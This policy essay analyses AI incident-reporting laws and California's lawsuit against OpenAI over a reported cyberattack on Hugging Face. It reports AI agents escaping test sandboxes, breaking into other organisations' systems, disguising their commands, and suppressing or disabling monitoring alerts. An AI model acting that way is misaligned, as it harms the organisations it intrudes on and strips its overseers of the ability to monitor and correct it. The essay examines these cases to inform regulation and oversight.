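Nobody is known to have died or been hurt in the attack, and no one has estimated the damage at close to $1 billion. An incident in which a developer loses control of hundreds of agents and they break into another company can therefore fall outside the first three categories.

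This was partly deliberate. An analysis for the California Assembly lists an amendment to the bill that narrowed some types of incident to those that actually result in harm. KQED says lawmakers softened the bill to overcome the industry's objections. An earlier draft might have covered more near misses.

KQED's second reason is less convincing. The law's exception for tests applies only to the fourth category, and only if the evaluation is "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. Anthropic challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system, so it would have a good case for applying the exception to a breakout there. OpenAI told its agents to attack practice targets but didn't ask them to deceive OpenAI. METR and Redwood found that some agents had disguised their commands anyway, so a lawyer could argue that the fourth category applied. OpenAI could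 reply that these tricks were small and that breaking through a software flaw isn't deception. No court has decided the question.

A later case may fit the fourth category better. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's attorney general says OpenAI reported in October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The case would fit if the agents did so by deceiving OpenAI, outside a test of that behaviour, and if this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

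A wider definition might have helped after an internal OpenAI team noticed agents on the internet around 26 May. If the law had counted any escape from a sandbox, a report would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the attack. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours from when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. A wider definition would not have sped up OpenAI's announcement in July, because the company told the public within two days of the alert that led to the discovery.

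But an official who received such a report could have done little with it. According to Counsel Stack, California's form asks for the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, but not the cause. The reporting sections of the New York and Illinois laws let officials review reports and pass them to other agencies, but not order a test to stop. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, compared the attack to a recent food poisoning outbreak, during which a California company said it would remove its lettuce from sale while federal officials investigated.

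A report in May might have been most useful inside OpenAI. Somebody would have had to write down what the team had seen and ask a lawyer or manager whether it counted, and the leaders who dealt with the package service in July might then have known about the message board.

Illinois has adopted nearly the same four categories, so its law will leave the same gap when it takes effect. The governor signed it in early July 2026, before the public knew about the Hugging Face attack. The EU's code is broader and requires an initial report within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one is hurt. That probably fits the attack better, though it is less clear how the EU's rules apply to a prototype that OpenAI never put on the market.

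### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. Reuters describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. No court has ruled on Bonta's allegations.

He makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). He alleges under California's Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also alleges that the unsafe testing is a public nuisance, an activity that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim is for penalties under SB 53.

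California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and fast development before safety. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their safeguards for testing, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and broke its internal policies. He also says OpenAI had assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control.

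OpenAI's own account of the warnings before the attack supports some of this. The causal claim about growth needs more evidence, because nothing public shows why the on-call staff let a test continue on 27 June. They may have misread the alert or worried about delaying a model. Bonta's version also differs from OpenAI's in at least one detail. He says OpenAI claims it didn't learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack, but OpenAI's technical report describes an internal alert on 19 July, before the two companies connected their investigations.

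The most striking new allegation is that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, although Bonta made them sound like attacks on companies by calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Some may have been as harmless as the agent that asked a chatbot for the capital of France. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran or what it counted as losing control. Bonta says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

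He wants the court to order OpenAI to test and develop its models safely, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty for the two OpenAI organisations named in the suit could reach $400,000. If the court counted each of a million customers who saw a misleading statement, it could reach billions. The order would probably affect OpenAI's behaviour more than a $400,000 penalty would. A judge would first need to define safe testing, and could borrow from the repairs OpenAI announced in August, such as the two barriers between risky code and the internet. If the order included those repairs, OpenAI could no longer relax them on its own.

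OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office. Agents have escaped at other labs, which weakens the claim that OpenAI's particular culture caused the attack but doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards. In September, Bonta told TheWrap that his office was also examining Anthropic.

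The case could produce evidence about OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the attack, which METR and Redwood's agreement with the company left out. A court can compel a company to hand over internal messages and its staff to testify, so Bonta may learn whom the team told in May and who approved the restart on 7 July. If the parties settle early, the public may never see that evidence.

Other states acted sooner. On 3 August, 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). They asked it to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers, and stop the tests that led to the attack until it could show it could run them responsibly. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena three weeks later. None of the 15 is from California, New York or Illinois, which have laws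 on frontier AI safety, so states without such a law were just as ready to investigate. The attorneys general cited ordinary consumer protection and privacy laws.

### Do binding rules date too quickly?

Any rule about AI may be out of date by the time it takes effect. Newsom raised a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". The same objection applies to SB 53, which he signed, because it also sets a threshold for computing power. A smaller model could still do harm if it had the right tools and a badly built sandbox.

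Legislators have mostly left the details to the labs. In Illinois a lab will have to review its framework every year and explain how it incorporates national and international standards. From 2029 the state will publish a yearly report with any recommended changes to the law. This approach should keep the rules current, but it also lets the companies write much of them.

The Hugging Face attack is only partly an example of a law becoming outdated within months. Models' ability to escape from tests was already well known when legislators passed SB 53, and the legislators chose to require reports mainly after serious harm. A broader definition of an incident, such as "the model reached a system that the developer had not authorised it to use", would not need rewriting with every new model. It would have covered the agents in May and July as well as the one in September.

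### Do they reward paperwork?

A lab could publish an excellent framework without changing what it does, much as many Ontario hospitals seem to have done with the surgical checklist. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. It also questioned whether a law centred on disclosure can adequately address catastrophic risk.

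Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* argues for starting with consistent disclosure, which builds the evidence that later rules will need without freezing a technology many people consider valuable. This is a good argument for a first law, but it is less persuasive if the disclosures leave out the incidents regulators would learn the most from.

Paperwork is also more useful when somebody can check it. A false statement about a framework breaks the law in New York and Illinois, and an auditor or a court can compare a written promise with the lab's conduct. It would help further to require evidence from practice, such as the date on which a lab last tested every route to a model, or how many minutes it took to stop a run in its last unannounced drill. A lab could still fake this evidence, but producing it without doing the work would be harder than writing another page of policy.

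### Do they discourage disclosure?

This objection has become stronger since November. OpenAI searched its records, found more than 80 losses of control and told the attorney general, who then put the number in a lawsuit. Another lab's lawyers may well conclude that not counting such incidents is safer. A lab that stops looking for its own errors will stop fixing them, so a rule that punishes disclosure could make the public less safe.

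Legislators have tried to reduce this risk. Incident reports in New York and Illinois are exempt from freedom of information requests, and the public will see only anonymous totals. Illinois also excuses false statements that a lab made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. However, the agency can still pass a report to other officials, and nothing in Illinois's reporting rules prevents an attorney general from acting on it. Promising not to penalise labs for honest mistakes that they report promptly would give them more reason to report. The promise should not cover lying or ignoring known warnings, but distinguishing these from honest mistakes would be difficult in a case like OpenAI's.

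Voluntary disclosure is a poor alternative to mandatory disclosure. Reuters found that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed escapes weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. On 16 September OpenAI published a new policy that favours disclosure even when an incident's significance is uncertain. OpenAI was facing inquiries from several states at the time, which may have encouraged this openness, though the timing alone can't prove it.

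The present fines don't make reporting attractive to a lab that cares only about money. Suppose it finds an embarrassing incident that it must report, and outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering it. If the maximum fine is $1 million, the expected fine for hiding the incident is at most $100,000. Reporting it could easily cost more if it led to a lawsuit or a delayed launch. At the EU's maximum for a company with $20 billion in revenue, the expected fine would be $60 million.

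Protecting whistleblowers raises the chance that a violation is discovered, rather than the size of the fine. Illinois will require large labs to offer an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and share the reports with directors every quarter. This would address some of the criticism of the labs' own policies. But the special protections in California and Illinois apply only to staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who builds training tasks and notices something odd may not qualify. Illinois protects these staff when they go to public officials, their managers or colleagues with authority to investigate, but its law doesn't mention outside assessors. A researcher who takes the same concern to METR would have to rely on other laws for protection.
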